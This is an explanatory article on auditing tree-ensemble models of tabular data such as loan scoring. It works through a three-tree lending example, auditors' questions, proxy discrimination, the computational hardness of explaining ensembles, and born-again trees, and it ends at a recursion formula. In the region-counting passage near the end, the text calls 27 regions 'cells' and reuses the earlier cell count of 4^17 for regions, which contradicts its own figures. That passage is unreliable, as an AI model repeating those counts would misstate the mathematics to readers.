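# Explaining tree ensembles in order to audit models of tabular data

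## How single trees, forests and boosted trees decide, and what an auditor asks

Banks, welfare offices and hospitals use statistical models to judge how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, which benefit claims deserve a second look, and which patients may have heart disease. The input is usually a table with one row per person and one named column per fact, such as age, income or debt. A model that takes one such row as input is a tabular model, and the columns are its features. For many years the strongest general-purpose tabular models were tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, often several hundred.

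In an audit, a regulator, internal reviewer or outside researcher examines such a model to find out how it treats the people it scores. A person can read a small tree from top to bottom but cannot keep track of five hundred, so auditors work from summaries, each of which captures only part of the ensemble's behaviour. A summary may be a single tree that stands in for the ensemble, a short list of rules, a ranking of the features, a number for each feature's share in one person's score, or a proof that certain facts about a person were enough to decide the case.

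### One tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. A row starts at the top (the root), and each answer sends it down one of two branches until it reaches an end point (a leaf), which holds the output.

A lender records whether each applicant has high income, low debt and long job tenure, meaning time with the current employer. One of its trees, tree 1, first splits applicants by tenure. It approves those with long tenure, and it approves the rest if their income is high and refuses them otherwise. The conditions between the root and a leaf make up a path, and the same conditions written as an if-then sentence make up a rule. Tree 1 has three leaves and therefore three rules, such as "if tenure is short and income is high, approve".

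Real trees work with numbers, and an algorithm chooses the questions from past cases. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, describe the standard procedure. The algorithm puts all the training rows at the root, tries every feature with every possible cut-off, and keeps the pair that leaves the smallest total error in the two resulting groups. It then repeats the search inside each group. The finished tree divides all possible rows into $M$ regions $R_1, \dots, R_M$ that do not overlap, one per leaf, and gives every row in a region the same output $\hat{y}_m$:

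$$\hat{f}_{\text{tree}}(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \hat{y}_m \, \mathbb{1}(x \in R_m)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the sum reduces to a single term. For a yes-or-no question, $\hat{y}_m$ is either the more common answer among the training rows in leaf $m$ or the share of those rows with a "yes".

The search for splits is greedy. It takes the best split available at each point and never goes back, so it can miss a weak first split that would have allowed a very good second one. Trees are also unstable, in that those fitted to different samples of the same data can differ a great deal. This instability hurts accuracy. It should also make an auditor wary of reading much into the order of splits in any one tree, because that order may reflect the sample more than the population.

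### Forests and boosted trees

A random forest turns the instability to advantage. The algorithm draws $B$ new samples from the training rows, with replacement, grows a deep tree on each, and averages the outputs:

$$\hat{f}_{\text{forest}}(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \hat{f}^{\,b}_{\text{tree}}(x)$$

When each tree outputs 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse", this average is the share of trees that approve, and a majority vote approves when that share exceeds one half.

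Averaging helps only to the extent that the trees differ. If each tree's output has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two trees have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average of $B$ trees is $\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\sigma^2$. Adding trees shrinks only the second term. To lower $\rho$, Breiman's 2001 random forest considers only a random subset of the features at each split, typically a third of them or the square root of their number. This keeps one strong feature from being at the top of every tree. It also means an auditor may find a feature in many trees simply because a better one was left out of the random subsets.

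The lender now uses a forest of three trees and follows the majority vote. Tree 1 approves if income is high or tenure is long. Tree 2 approves if debt is low. Tree 3 approves if tenure is long.

| Tenure | Income | Debt | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Share approving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | high | low | yes | yes | yes | 3/3 | approve |
| long | high | high | yes | no | yes | 2/3 | approve |
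| long | low | low | yes | yes | yes | 3/3 | approve |
| long | low | high | yes | no | yes | 2/3 | approve |
| short | high | low | yes | yes | no | 2/3 | approve |
| short | high | high | yes | no | no | 1/3 | refuse |
| short | low | low | no | yes | no | 1/3 | refuse |
| short | low | high | no | no | no | 0/3 | refuse |

Long tenure always secures two votes, those of trees 1 and 3. With short tenure, tree 3 votes against approval, so the applicant needs the votes of both other trees, which takes a high income and a low debt. The forest therefore approves when tenure is long, or when income is high and debt is low. No single tree contains that rule, or even uses both income and debt. The combination arises from counting the votes, so someone who carefully read all three trees separately could still miss it.

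Boosted trees grow one after another, each correcting the errors so far. In gradient boosting, the commonest variant, the algorithm fits a small tree, computes how far its predictions fall from the truth, and fits the next tree to those gaps. Suppose that repayment counts as 1 and default as 0, and that an applicant in the training data did repay. The first tree gives 0.6, which leaves a gap of 0.4. The second tree puts the applicant in a leaf where the average gap is 0.3. A learning rate, a setting that shrinks each correction, might halve this, so that the running total becomes 0.75 and the third tree works on the remaining 0.25. The final output is a weighted sum:

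$$\hat{f}_{\text{boost}}(x) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \omega_b \, \hat{f}^{\,b}_{\text{tree}}(x)$$

where $\omega_b$ is the weight of tree $b$. For yes-or-no outcomes the sum usually stands for log-odds, and the software converts it into a probability with the formula $1/(1+e^{-f})$. Common programs of this type are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

If the lender kept its three trees but gave them weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and approved when the total passed one half, tree 2 would decide every case, and tenure and income would have no effect. Each tree in a forest is a complete, if mediocre, model of the loan decision, whereas the two-hundredth tree of a boosted ensemble is only a small correction to the sum of the 199 before it and can't sensibly be read alone as a lending policy.

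### Score and decision

A forest's score is the share of its trees that vote to approve, and a boosted model's score is the sum of its trees' outputs. The lender compares the score with a threshold to decide yes or no. Auditors should distinguish the score from the decision, which people often confuse.

In the loan example, the threshold is one half. If the lender instead required all three votes, the trees and scores would stay the same, but the forest would approve only applicants with long tenure and low debt, and income would no longer affect any decision. If one vote were enough, the forest would approve anyone with long tenure, high income or low debt. An explanation of decisions at one threshold can therefore be wrong at another, while an explanation of the score may describe differences, such as three votes rather than two, that changed nobody's outcome.

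A person may also be involved between the score and the outcome. The European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), a summary of its meetings with 13 banks, reports that credit-scoring models support human decisions, except for small retail loans, which banks often automate. But the banks meant different things by human involvement, and at some it was limited to explaining the decision to customers who asked.

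### How good they are, and who uses them

*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) shows how adding trees can make a model more accurate but harder to read. It predicts household income from an American survey with 4,000 respondents. A single tree with four rules accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in income among people outside the training data. A boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each six questions deep, accounted for 55 per cent. But a tree of that depth can have 64 leaves, so an auditor reading the whole ensemble would have up to 32,000 rules to read. In 2001 Leo Breiman, who devised random forests, graded them A+ for prediction and F for interpretability.

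Tree ensembles are no longer the only top performers in prediction. Their main rivals are tabular foundation models, neural networks that a developer trains once on a vast number of mostly synthetic tables. Such a network takes a lender's past cases as context and predicts new ones without further fitting. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. TabPFN-3, a foundation model from the company Prior Labs, reached 0.764 with no tuning, and CatBoost, the best tree ensemble, reached 0.750 after tuning. In a further test on nine of the datasets, the gap narrowed from 0.700 against 0.677 at 750 cases to 0.763 against 0.754 at 30,000.

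Which type of model is most accurate depends on the table. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, ran untuned models on 1,815 datasets and found a near tie, with boosted trees best on 31.6 per cent, conventional neural networks on 33.9 and an older TabPFN on 34.5. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 11 models on 142 datasets, found foundation models level or ahead on tables of up to 100,000 rows, and trees and tuned neural networks ahead on larger ones. The older methods were also ahead on grouped data, where the test cases come from, say, a hospital absent from the training data. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the newer model ranks first on that benchmark overall, though tuned neural networks still do best on the grouped, large and time-ordered datasets. The case for choosing trees for their accuracy is therefore weaker than it was a year ago, and on small and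 medium tables it has mostly gone.

Lenders also need more from a score than a ranking. In the comparison by Baesens and colleagues, TabPFN-3 understated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, whereas CatBoost tended to overstate it. Such errors matter little to a lender that only ranks applicants, but one that used TabPFN-3 to approve everybody with a predicted risk below 5 per cent would approve more people than it intended unless it first recalibrated the scores.

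Practice changes more slowly than benchmark results. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, found that tree-based models were the main type for both credit scoring and fraud detection in the ECB's sample of 13 banks, though they warn against generalising from it. In the Bank of England's survey of 118 firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), gradient boosting made up 32 per cent of all reported uses of AI. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, came second with 10 per cent. Public bodies have also used boosted ensembles, as Rotterdam did to score welfare recipients for investigation.

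### What an auditor asks

Five questions cover most of what people want from an audit of such a model:

1. Which features matter?
2. What settled this person's case?
3. What would reverse it?
4. Does a protected attribute, or something that stands in for one, change outcomes?
5. How often is the model wrong for each group?

Professional users of forests ask somewhat different questions. For *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation*, Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025) interviewed two researchers who classify data with forests, and surveyed earlier work. They identified five tasks: understanding the overall logic, understanding one decision, judging overall performance, judging performance for particular classes, and ranking the features. Two interviews are thin evidence, but the list unsurprisingly omits reversing a decision and protected attributes, since these are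 legal concerns and concerns of the people the model has refused.

In the loan example, one can measure which features matter by counting how often changing a single feature flips the decision. Changing tenure does so for three of the four combinations of income and debt. Changing income does so in one case out of four (short tenure, low debt), and so does changing debt (short tenure, high income). Tenure therefore matters most if the eight kinds of applicant are equally common. But among recent graduates, none of whom has long tenure, the decision depends only on income and debt. A ranking of features always depends on the population, and here it also depends on the majority threshold.

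A decision about a single person can be explained by a sufficient reason, a set of the person's feature values that fixes the decision whatever the other features are. Ben has a high income, high debt and short tenure, and the forest refuses him. Short tenure and high debt together are a sufficient reason, because with those two values the forest refuses him at any income. Short tenure alone is not, since the forest would approve him if his debt were low. All of his feature values together are trivially sufficient, so the useful sets are those from which nothing can be dropped. A person can have more than one such set. An applicant with long tenure, high income and low debt has two, "tenure is long" and "income is high and debt is low", and a lender can truthfully report either. With three trees, one can check all this by hand, but for large forests, even checking one proposed set is computationally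 hard in general.

A counterfactual is a change to a person's features that would reverse the decision. Ben could either reduce his debt or stay longer in his job. An applicant with short tenure, low income and high debt would have to either lengthen their tenure or both raise their income and reduce their debt. Counterfactuals describe only how the model behaves. If Ben pays off part of his debt by borrowing from a cousin, the forest will approve him, but he may be no more likely to repay. Some counterfactuals are also useless as advice because the person can't make the change in time, such as gaining ten years of tenure by next month.

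Protected attributes, the characteristics that anti-discrimination law covers, are harder to audit because a model can favour one group without using the attribute itself. The lender's forest has no column for age. Suppose that "long tenure" means ten years, that no applicant under 28 has it, and that 60 per cent of applicants over 50 do. Suppose too that 40 per cent of the short-tenure applicants in each group have both high income and low debt. The forest then approves 40 per cent of applicants under 28 and 76 per cent of those over 50 (60 per cent through tenure, plus 40 per cent of the rest). Tenure is here a proxy for age, a feature that carries much the same information. Because there is no age column, the auditor cannot delete it or test the model by changing an applicant's age and watching the score. The auditor can find the gap only by comparing outcomes between the groups. Whether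 the gap is unlawful depends partly on how well tenure predicts repayment.

Auditors often explain an ensemble with a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for it. For the lender's forest, one possible surrogate is the rule "approve if tenure is long". It gives the same decision as the forest for seven of the eight kinds of applicant and differs only for those with short tenure, high income and low debt. Its fidelity, the share of its outputs that match the ensemble's, is 87.5 per cent if all eight kinds are equally common. If that one kind makes up 40 per cent of real applicants, fidelity falls to 60 per cent. Fidelity is separate from accuracy. If those applicants mostly default, the surrogate would predict repayment better than the forest does but would still misrepresent how the forest treats them.

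How often the model is wrong for each group is the only question an auditor cannot answer by inspecting the trees, because the answer depends on what people did after the model made its predictions.

The tools in common use mainly address the first two questions. In the Bank of England survey, 72 per cent of firms used feature importance, which ranks the features overall, and 64 per cent used Shapley values, which divide a score among the features. Neither method alone shows what change would reverse a refusal.

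### What an auditor can see

The questions that an auditor can answer depend on what the owner of the model hands over.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Questions it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Submit rows and read the score or decision | What would reverse a case, by trial; which features move the output; whether altering a protected column has an effect |
| Model file | Inspect every split, leaf and weight | Exact reasons and counterfactuals; whether the model uses a column at all |
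| Training data | Study the people behind the model | Which features are proxies; which groups are scarce; which features matter for realistic applicants |
| Outcome labels | Compare predictions with what happened | Error rates, overall and by group |

Eight queries are enough to reconstruct the lender's forest. With thirty yes-or-no features there are more than a billion possible rows, so an auditor can query only a sample of them. The auditor can still refute a claimed sufficient reason by finding one counterexample, but can no longer prove one. Receiving the score as well as the decision also helps, because an applicant with one vote and an applicant with none get the same refusal.

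The model file gives an auditor the exact rules of the trees. From these, the auditor can establish that the forest approves every applicant with long tenure, but needs data to find out how many such applicants there are and how old they are. The file may also lack the approval threshold, which may be stored in another system or in a policy document.

Training data can help an auditor compare groups, provided that they include the protected attribute. Lenders often do not record ethnicity, for example, so the auditor must first obtain it elsewhere or estimate it. Training data also describe earlier applicants, who may differ from those the model scores now.

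In decisions like this, outcome labels are incomplete because the lender learns whether approved applicants repaid but never whether Ben, whom it refused, would have. The records therefore don't show wrongful refusals, and an error rate calculated from approved loans alone reflects only wrongful approvals. In credit modelling, estimating the missing outcomes is called reject inference, and Baesens and colleagues count it among the persistent difficulties of modelling default.

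## Why many trees are harder to explain than one

An ensemble of 500 trees of depth six can contain 32,000 rules. An auditor who spent one minute on each would need about 530 hours, or thirteen working weeks. The auditor would still not know how the model decides, because each applicant matches 500 rules at once, one per tree, and the score combines all their outputs. To predict what the model will do, the auditor also has to know which rules can apply together.

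### Rules add up, but cells multiply

Suppose that the trees of an ensemble compare income only with 20,000, 35,000 and 50,000. These thresholds cut the income scale into four intervals, and the model treats any two incomes in the same interval alike. Thresholds on the other features cut their scales in the same way, and together the cuts divide the space of possible applicants into boxes, or cells. All applicants in a cell reach the same leaf in every tree and therefore get the same score. If the ensemble has $p$ features and uses $t_j$ different thresholds on feature $j$, the number of cells is

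$$\prod_{j=1}^{p} (t_j + 1)$$

The lender's forest has three features with one threshold each, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells, so the table with eight rows described it completely. With three thresholds on each of 17 features, only 51 in all, there are $4^{17}$ cells, about 17 billion. An ensemble of 500 trees of depth six can have up to 31,500 splits. If they all used different thresholds, spread evenly over 17 features, there would be more than $10^{55}$ cells.

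The number of cells is only an upper limit on how complicated the model can be. Neighbouring cells often get the same decision, and the lender's eight cells reduce to the rule "tenure is long, or income is high and debt is low". A single tree with 52 leaves could also contain all 51 thresholds, and its grid would have the same 17 billion cells, but the tree groups them into 52 regions and gives the output for each.

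An ensemble comes with no such list. Its regions are the overlaps between leaves of different trees, so finding them requires working out which leaves are compatible. The lender's trees have three, two and two leaves, which gives 12 combinations, but only six can occur. For example, nobody can be in both the long-tenure leaf of tree 1 and the short-tenure leaf of tree 3. With 500 trees, trying every combination is infeasible. A cleverer method might still answer particular questions without trying them all, and complexity theory can help determine whether one exists.

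### Five questions about one decision

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. A problem is in polynomial time if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. If the work grows as the square, for example, doubling the input multiplies the work by four. If it grows exponentially, each additional feature may double the work. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed calling one type of model more interpretable than another if a computer can answer questions about its decisions with less work.

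Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, applied the same measure to random forests, which use majority votes, and boosted trees, which use weighted votes. They compared a single tree with an ensemble on five questions. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, had already settled two of these questions for majority votes: checking a sufficient reason and finding the smallest counterfactual.

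To check whether a set of facts is a sufficient reason for one tree's decision, an auditor fixes those facts, deletes every branch that contradicts them and checks whether all the remaining leaves give the same decision. This takes polynomial time. In an ensemble, the remaining leaves of each tree may disagree, and the auditor must find out whether enough of the dissenting ones can occur together to change the outcome. That problem is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, a "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, the proof that a set is not sufficient is one applicant who shares the facts but gets the other decision. As far as anyone knows, a "yes" answer has no such short proof in general. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in coNP, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them.

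The smallest counterfactual is the one that changes the fewest features. With one tree, the auditor can find it by checking each leaf that holds the opposite decision and choosing the one whose path conflicts with the fewest of the person's values. This also takes polynomial time. In an ensemble, a change that moves the person to an approving leaf in one tree may move them to a refusing leaf in another, and deciding whether a given number of changes is enough is NP-complete. In NP, unlike coNP, it is the "yes" answers that have short proofs. If two changes are enough, for example, the proof is to name them and run the model once to confirm the new decision. The measure counts a rise in income of one euro and a rise of 50,000 as one change each, so the smallest counterfactual may not be the easiest to achieve.

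Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for one tree. An auditor can shorten a sufficient reason by dropping facts one at a time for as long as the rest still settle the decision, which is quick for one tree, but the result depends on the order. For the applicant with long tenure, high income and low debt, dropping income first leaves tenure alone as the reason, while dropping tenure first leaves income and debt, which can't be shortened further. For an ensemble, finding the smallest sufficient reason is complete for the class $\Sigma_2^P$. One has to guess a set of facts, as in NP, and then confirm that it is sufficient, which is itself a coNP problem. Researchers believe that this class is strictly harder than both NP and coNP.

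An auditor may also want to know how often the decision would stay the same if only some of the facts were fixed. If only the short tenure of Ben, the refused applicant, is fixed, three of the four combinations of income and debt lead to refusal, a share of 75 per cent. With one tree, the auditor can add up the shares that end in each refusing leaf, because leaves of the same tree never overlap. Leaves of different trees do overlap, so the same addition would count some applicants several times. Computing the share for an ensemble is #P-complete ("sharp P"). This class consists of problems of counting solutions, and researchers believe it is harder still. The share also treats all combinations as equally likely, which they seldom are among real applicants.

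A feature's Shapley value measures its share in a decision. It is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, taken over all the orders in which the features could become known. If the features vary independently, a computer can calculate Shapley values for one tree in polynomial time. For an ensemble's yes-or-no decision, calculating them is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every counting problem in the class #P, because they reveal how many possible rows the ensemble approves. The Shapley values of one decision add up to the difference between that decision, written as 1 or 0, and the average decision over all possible rows. Ben's add up to 0 − 5/8, so anyone who had them could infer that the forest approves five of the eight kinds of applicant. Shapley values for the ensemble's score, which is a plain sum over the trees, take only polynomial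 time.

| Question | One tree | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Smallest counterfactual | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Share of cases with the same decision | polynomial time | #P-complete |
| Shapley values of the decision | polynomial time | #P-hard |

The gap between the columns depends on standard assumptions, chiefly that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

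Auditors' questions about the model as a whole are also harder to answer for ensembles than for single trees. In *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues examined nine questions, including whether a rise in a feature such as income can ever turn an approval into a refusal, and whether a feature is irrelevant to every decision. All nine were tractable for a single tree, and none was tractable for random forests or boosted trees. The question about irrelevance matters for protected attributes. A column that appears in no tree has no effect, but a column that appears in many trees may have none either, as with tenure and income when the lender gave tree 2 a weight of 0.6, so that tree 2 decided every case.

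### How a vote of small trees encodes a logic problem

The hardness proofs rely on the fact that a majority vote can express a logical "or". Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone who meets at least one of three rules: tenure is long; income is high and debt is low; tenure is short and debt is high. It builds one small tree per rule, which approves only the people who meet that rule, and adds two trees that approve everybody. Approval then takes three of the five votes. An applicant who meets a rule gets at least three, one from that rule's tree and two from the trees that approve everybody. An applicant who meets none gets only two and is rejected. For $n$ rules, the lender needs $n-1$ trees that approve everybody, making $2n-1$ trees in all.

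This forest does not approve everybody, because someone with short tenure, low income and low debt meets none of its three rules. With three features, one can find this person by checking eight cases. For larger forests, such as one with 300 features and a thousand rules, every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of features in the worst case. Deciding whether every possible applicant meets at least one rule in a list is a classic coNP-complete problem, even when each rule has only three conditions, which a tree with four leaves can express.

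If the forest approves everybody, no fact about an applicant is needed to settle the decision, so the empty set is a sufficient reason. A fast method for checking sufficient reasons would therefore solve the logic problem too. In an extended version of their conference paper, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) base many of their hardness proofs on the question of whether a model gives every case the same decision.

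### Small trees do not help, but few trees do

Keeping each tree small does not remove the difficulty. The trees in the construction above are already tiny, and Bassan and colleagues prove that all five questions stay hard for trees of some small fixed size. Finding the smallest counterfactual is hard even when each tree has only two splits. Suppose a town wants cameras at as few junctions as possible while watching every street from at least one end, which is a well-known NP-complete problem. Let each junction be a yes-or-no feature and each street a tree that votes yes if there is a camera at either end. Then add trees that always vote no, one fewer than there are streets, so that a yes majority requires a yes from every street's tree. Starting from a town without cameras, the smallest counterfactual is the smallest set of junctions that covers every street.

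Some of these problems are easier when every tree has only one question. Each tree then depends on a single feature, so the model's total is a sum of contributions, one per feature. To check a sufficient reason, the auditor can give every feature outside the reason its least favourable value and run the model once.

Having fewer trees does make most of the questions easier. Bassan and colleagues show that four of the five can be answered in polynomial time when the number of trees is fixed. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is hard even for one tree. The algorithms go through combinations of leaves, one from each tree. For each combination, they check whether the conditions contradict each other and, if they don't, add up the votes. Three trees with eight leaves each have $8^3 = 512$ combinations, while five hundred such trees have $8^{500}$, a number with 452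 digits.

In the lender's forest, the method shows that short tenure alone is not a sufficient reason for Ben's refusal. The auditor fixes short tenure and keeps only the leaves that can still be reached and vote to approve. Tree 1 has one ("income is high"), tree 2 has one ("debt is low") and tree 3 has none. The two leaves are compatible, so two of the three trees would approve an applicant with short tenure, high income and low debt. This applicant is the counterexample. For larger forests, the computer draws a point for each leaf that fits the claimed reason but votes against the original decision. It joins two points if their leaves come from different trees and have compatible conditions. The claimed reason fails exactly when there is a group of points, from more than half of the trees, that are all joined to one another. Such a group is called a clique, and decades of work on finding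 cliques can be useful here.

But "few" has to mean very few, because twenty trees with eight leaves each already have about $10^{18}$ combinations of leaves. Under another standard assumption, no algorithm can confine the effect of the number of trees to a separate factor in its running time, so the extra time needed when each tree is made larger rises steeply with the number of trees.

The benefit does not extend to other simple models either. A linear model, such as a traditional credit scorecard, adds up points and compares the total with a threshold. Bassan and colleagues show that an ensemble of two linear models can be hard to explain. For example, one model might approve applicants whose total is below a target and the other those whose total is above it, with one approval being enough. The ensemble then refuses only applicants whose total equals the target, and finding out whether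 any such applicant exists is another NP-complete problem. A computer can go through a tree's leaves one by one, but a linear model has no comparable list.

Bassan and colleagues conclude that lenders and others who build ensembles should prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones. Three trees with a thousand leaves each have a billion combinations of leaves, which a computer can handle, while 500 trees with four leaves each have about $10^{301}$. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how much the change would reduce accuracy.

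The variance formula for random forests gives a rough estimate of how much is lost by using only a few trees. If any two trees have a correlation of 0.3, averaging three trees leaves 0.3 + 0.7/3 = 53 per cent of the variance of a single tree, and averaging 500 leaves 30 per cent. The smaller forest's predictions would have about three-quarters more variance. The correlation depends on the data, and variance is only part of a model's error. There is no equally simple formula for boosted trees, but in the household income example, 500 of them explained about twice as much of the variation as a single tree with four rules. That is an extreme comparison, and a few deep trees would probably do better than that single tree.

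### Is a single tree transparent?

Breiman gave forests their low grade for interpretability in his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, where he gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He described tracing how a hundred trees arrived at a vote as a Herculean task. He still did not conclude that people should prefer the single tree, because he thought the purpose of a model is to provide information about the world, and an accurate model that is hard to read can provide more of it than a readable one that predicts badly.

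The A+ for single trees also needs qualifying. People usually explain a tree's decision by reading out its path, but a path can contain conditions that played no part in the decision. The smallest tree that makes the same decisions as the lender's forest tests tenure first, and long tenure leads to approval. If tenure is short, it tests income, and low income leads to refusal. If income is high, it tests debt, and low debt leads to approval and high debt to refusal. No smaller tree can match the forest, because the decision depends on all three features and this tree tests each only once.

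Ben's path in this tree is "tenure is short, income is high and debt is high, so refuse". His high income did not contribute to the refusal, since short tenure and high debt are enough for a refusal whatever the income. Income is on the path only because the tree needs that split to classify other applicants. Likewise, the path for an applicant with short tenure, high income and low debt suggests that short tenure was a reason for the approval, although long tenure would have led to approval too. A lender that copied these paths into its letters would mislead people about what counts in their favour.

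*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) gives a quick test for needless conditions. An auditor can drop a condition if every path to the opposite decision still conflicts with at least one remaining condition. The tree has two approving paths, "tenure is long" and "tenure is short, income is high and debt is low". If the auditor drops Ben's income, his short tenure still rules out the first path and his high debt still rules out the second, so income can go. Dropping debt as well would open the second path, and dropping tenure instead would open the first, so both have to stay. The work grows with the square of the tree's size, which is trivial for a computer.

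Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found needless conditions in trees from several learning algorithms, in trees optimised to be small, and in textbook examples. They also prove that, for some functions, even the smallest possible tree has paths arbitrarily longer than the actual reason for the decision. They argue that decision trees should not be called interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. This seems too harsh, since their own algorithms remove the needless conditions from a tree in negligible time, while doing the same for a large forest is much harder. But their results do mean that a path is only a starting point for an explanation. Counterfactuals are less affected, because the paths to the opposite decision show directly what would have to change.

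An auditor might accept a set of facts that leads to the same decision in, say, 75 per cent of cases, but such a set can be harder to find than one that guarantees the decision. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can find even an irreducible set of this kind for every tree, although a simple method exists for sets that guarantee the decision. One obstacle is that dropping a fact can turn a set that fails the test into one that passes. In the lender's tree, short tenure and high income together lead to refusal in half of the cases, while short tenure alone does so in 75 per cent. An auditor who drops facts one at a time therefore cannot stop at the first failure. The problem is easier for some kinds of tree, such as those in which raising a feature's value can push the decision in only one direction.

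### Worst cases and human readers

All these results describe the worst case, so they show only that no fast method works for every ensemble. A forest that a bank has trained on its customers' data may be much easier to explain than the forests in the proofs, which contain automatic voters and rules chosen to make the problem hard. Solvers often find sufficient reasons for real forests. So an auditor should not accept a model owner's claim that explanation is computationally intractable as a reason for not trying.

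Whether a linear model or a tree is more interpretable also depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues found that finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy for a linear model and NP-complete for a tree, but that counting the cases with the same decision is easy for a tree and #P-complete for a linear model. They say their measure is a formal stand-in for interpretability, which others define in terms of human understanding.

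A model that is easier for people to read can be harder for a computer to explain. Many people would rather read a short set of if-then rules than a tree, yet Ordyniak and colleagues show that some explanations are harder to compute for rule sets than for trees. This is because rules can overlap, and a set of them is already the kind of "or" that the forest of small trees had to imitate. The difference hardly matters for ten rules, which both a person and a computer can handle. Conversely, a computer can quickly answer four of the five questions for a tree with 100,000 leaves, which nobody could read.

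## Turning a forest into one tree that decides identically

A computer can answer most questions about a single tree quickly, so an auditor might begin by converting the forest into one. Leo Breiman and Nong Shang proposed this in 1996 under the name "born again trees". *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) quotes their statement of the task, which is to "find the tree that best represents f(x)", the ensemble's prediction, given a probability distribution over the possible inputs. According to *Approximate Born Again tree ensembles* (Suknaic, 2021), they used the ensemble to create extra training rows and fitted an ordinary tree to the enlarged data. The ensemble can label any number of invented rows, so the tree can be trained on as many examples as needed. But the tree only approximates the ensemble, and it may decide differently where the invented rows are sparse.

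In 1999 Ross Quinlan merged three boosted trees into one that accounted for all possible inputs, and even that tree was too large to read. Vidal and Schiffer's *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) reuses Breiman and Shang's term "born-again" for a stricter goal, which is to find the smallest single tree that gives the forest's decision on every possible row. They call such a tree faithful and measure its size by its depth or number of leaves.

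### Collapsing the lender's forest

The lender's three trees have seven leaves between them. Tree 1 asks about tenure and, if it is short, about income. Tree 2 asks about debt, and tree 3 about tenure again. A crude way to combine them is to hang a copy of tree 2 under every leaf of tree 1, and then a copy of tree 3 under every leaf of the result. Each applicant now passes through all three trees in turn and ends at a leaf where one can count the votes. Applicants can reach only six of the 12 leaves:

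| Path | Votes to approve | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| long tenure, low debt | 3 | approve |
| long tenure, high debt | 2 | approve |
| short tenure, high income, low debt | 2 | approve |
| short tenure, high income, high debt | 1 | refuse |
| short tenure, low income, low debt | 1 | refuse |
| short tenure, low income, high debt | 0 | refuse |

When tenure is long, debt doesn't change the decision, so the first two leaves can merge. The last two can merge for the same reason. The result is the same four-leaf, depth-three tree in which Ben's path was needlessly long.

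Hanging trees under one another gives a combined tree no deeper than the sum of their depths. For the lender that sum is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, and merging brought the depth down to 3. Merging does not always reduce the depth. Suppose a forest has 21 trees, each with one yes-or-no question about a different feature. Whatever the order of the questions in a single tree, some applicants' first 20 answers will split ten to ten, so the tree must have a depth of 21. The forest has 42 leaves, and the smallest faithful tree has 705,432.

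The lender's four-leaf tree reproduces the decision but not the score. Its "long tenure" leaf contains both applicants with three votes and applicants with two. A tree that also reproduced the number of votes would need all six leaves, because debt changes the count for everybody. The difference in size is far greater for boosted trees, since almost every combination of leaves can have a different total. The four-leaf tree also works only for the current threshold, so if the lender began to require three votes, it would need a new tree.

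### Searching for the smallest tree

Ten trees with eight leaves each have about a billion combinations of leaves, so the crude method soon becomes impractical. It also does not guarantee the smallest tree. Vidal and Schiffer instead start from the cells. The forest's decision never changes within a cell, so running the forest on one applicant per cell is enough.

A region is a block of neighbouring cells, such as "short tenure, income between 20,000 and 50,000, any debt". Every node of a decision tree corresponds to a region, and the root corresponds to the whole space. If the forest uses $t_j$ thresholds on feature $j$, the number of regions is

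$$\prod_{j=1}^{p} \frac{(t_j+1)(t_j+2)}{2}$$

The lender's forest divides the feature space into 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 cells. A forest with three thresholds on each of 17 features would divide it into $4^{17}$, or about 17 billion, cells.

The algorithm breaks the problem into smaller versions of itself. Let $\Phi(R)$ be the depth of the shallowest tree that reproduces the forest's decisions in region $R$. Then

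$$\Phi(R) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if all cells in } R \text{ have the same decision} \\ 1 + \min_{j,\,\ell} \, \max\{\Phi(R^{-}_{j\ell}),\, \Phi(R^{+}_{j\ell})\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

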